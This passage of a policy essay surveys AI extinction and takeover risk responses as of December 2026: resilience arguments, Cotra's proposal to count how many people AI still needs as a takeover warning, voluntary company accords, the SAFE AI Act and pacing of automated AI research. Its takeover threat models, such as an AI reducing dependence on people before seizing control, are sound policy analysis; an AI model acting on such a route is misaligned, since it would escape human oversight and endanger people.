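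The strongest objection to relying on resilience is that it requires recovery, and people cannot recover from extinction or a permanent takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders would interrupt an attack long before that, which is a good answer for attacks that people foresee. The plan to change course is less reassuring, because nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have copied it.

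The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor propose could also take years to build, because it requires schools, hospitals, power companies and many government agencies to act. They call what the American government has done so far underwhelming. Although their view of AI is the calmest in the debate, it gives governments little reason to wait.

### Advice from RAND and Cotra

Michael Vermeer of RAND also rejects a shutdown. He writes in Scientific American that stopping AI does not make sense because people plainly care a lot about its benefits. He would reduce nuclear weapons, restrict the strongest greenhouse gases, watch more closely for new diseases and pay for AI safety research. All of these would be worth doing even if AI never threatened anyone.

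Most of these measures block particular routes to extinction, so they protect much better against an early attack than against a loss of control.

Cotra writes that people certainly shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient AI population before controlling AI and giving it the right goals, because AI might take over while it still needs workers. But she thinks self-sufficiency is useful to watch. A model that tried to take over soon would have to reduce its dependence on people, and investigators could look for such attempts. She has also called for a count of how many people AI still needs, which would show how fast AI's overall dependence is shrinking.

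The count could fail as a warning because it would fall for ordinary reasons. A chip factory that replaces half its technicians with robots looks like a commercial success, and few politicians would treat it as a danger signal. If nobody accepts the signal, it adds no warning time. Governments could address this by deciding in advance what they will do when the count falls below a certain level, much as Karnofsky suggests for companies.

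### Policy in December 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

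Amodei set out more detailed proposals on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they include independent evaluators inside companies and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. If a safeguard takes six years to put in place, a six-week delay does little to help it be ready in time. A mandatory 90-day wait before work on each successor would do more, because it would limit how quickly AI could improve AI.

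| Safeguard | Status in early December 2026 | When it would start |
|---|---|---|
| External safety auditors at six companies | Voluntary promise | By 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards for internal controls at the same companies | Voluntary promise | By 31 January 2027 |
| Global framework for AI risks | Request from the UN secretary-general | By November 2027, if countries agree |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Law, but postponed | December 2027 and August 2028 |
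| Emergency halts under the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Almost at once after passage |
| Most other parts of the SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | 18 months after passage |

The quickest safeguards are voluntary. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page agreement with the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach that relies on companies to police themselves. Three months from signature to auditors is fast, but a company could abandon the agreement just as quickly. The dates in the table come from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

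Laws are slower. Eleven AI bills passed a House of Representatives committee in July, but none had reached the floor when Saxena (2026) reported on them in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write the package, called it "a frustratingly slow process". In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on the most advanced AI as of 4 December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would also let officials limit how fast a company's AI improves.

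They call its 18-month wait its biggest problem. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found, they will grow 32-fold in that time. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that rules on AI improving AI must be in place within three to nine months. He puts his hope in California, where the legislature returns on 7 December and the governor has recommended emergency shutdown powers and a cap on the computing power companies devote to automated AI research. Wiblin's deadline rests on evidence that AI could do nearly all AI research by the summer of 2027. That forecast is far from certain, but none of the slower measures in the SAFE AI Act could meet his deadline.

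A government can act quickly when it already has the power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that officials used existing export controls, from 12 to 30 June, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. The case is encouraging for emergency suspensions, but the company obeyed and the models were still on its own computers.

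Europe, by contrast, has amended its rules to postpone duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties mainly concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices, so the delay has only a small effect on extinction risk, but it shows that lead time can grow after a law has passed. Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. That would be far faster than the talks on autonomous weapons.

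### What both sides can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that agreement on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs. There is a fair amount of common ground on policy. Even *AI is not normal technology*, which criticises their whole account of AI, says their policy conclusions may be right, because strong defences matter more if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

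| Measure | If the end could be sudden | If change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | Might reveal a hidden danger sooner | Shows how AI fails in real use |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Makes a quick attack harder | Also stops human terrorists |
| Counting the people AI still needs | Shows when an AI's reason to wait is fading | Shows how slowly automation spreads |
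| Wide release of open models | Nobody can undo it | Gives defenders the same tools as attackers |
| Halt to superintelligence research | Might be the only safeguard that works | Delays benefits and concentrates power |

Both sides have a reason to support the first three measures. Only people who expect slow change are likely to want more open models, and only those who fear a sudden end are likely to want a halt. The two sides also disagree about licences for new models, because Narayanan and Kapoor worry that officials who can decide which models a company may release will keep asking for more control.

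Testing before release is less divisive. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary tests as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. People who want a halt would consider such tests far too weak but have no obvious reason to oppose them.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has tried to find common ground on slowing AI down too. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are unsure whether slowing down would be worth it, but want governments to be able to do it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues favour measures that governments would have little reason to regret if the danger proves unreal, including technology that would let rival countries verify each other's promises.

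In the worked example, this preparation cuts lead time from six years towards one, and on those numbers the benefit far outweighs the effort. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be wary of some of it. A government that has built the tools to slow AI research can just as easily use them for a bad reason, and anyone who thinks the danger is remote will see that as a drawback. Fist and colleagues share the worry, and one of their criteria is to avoid any new regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.
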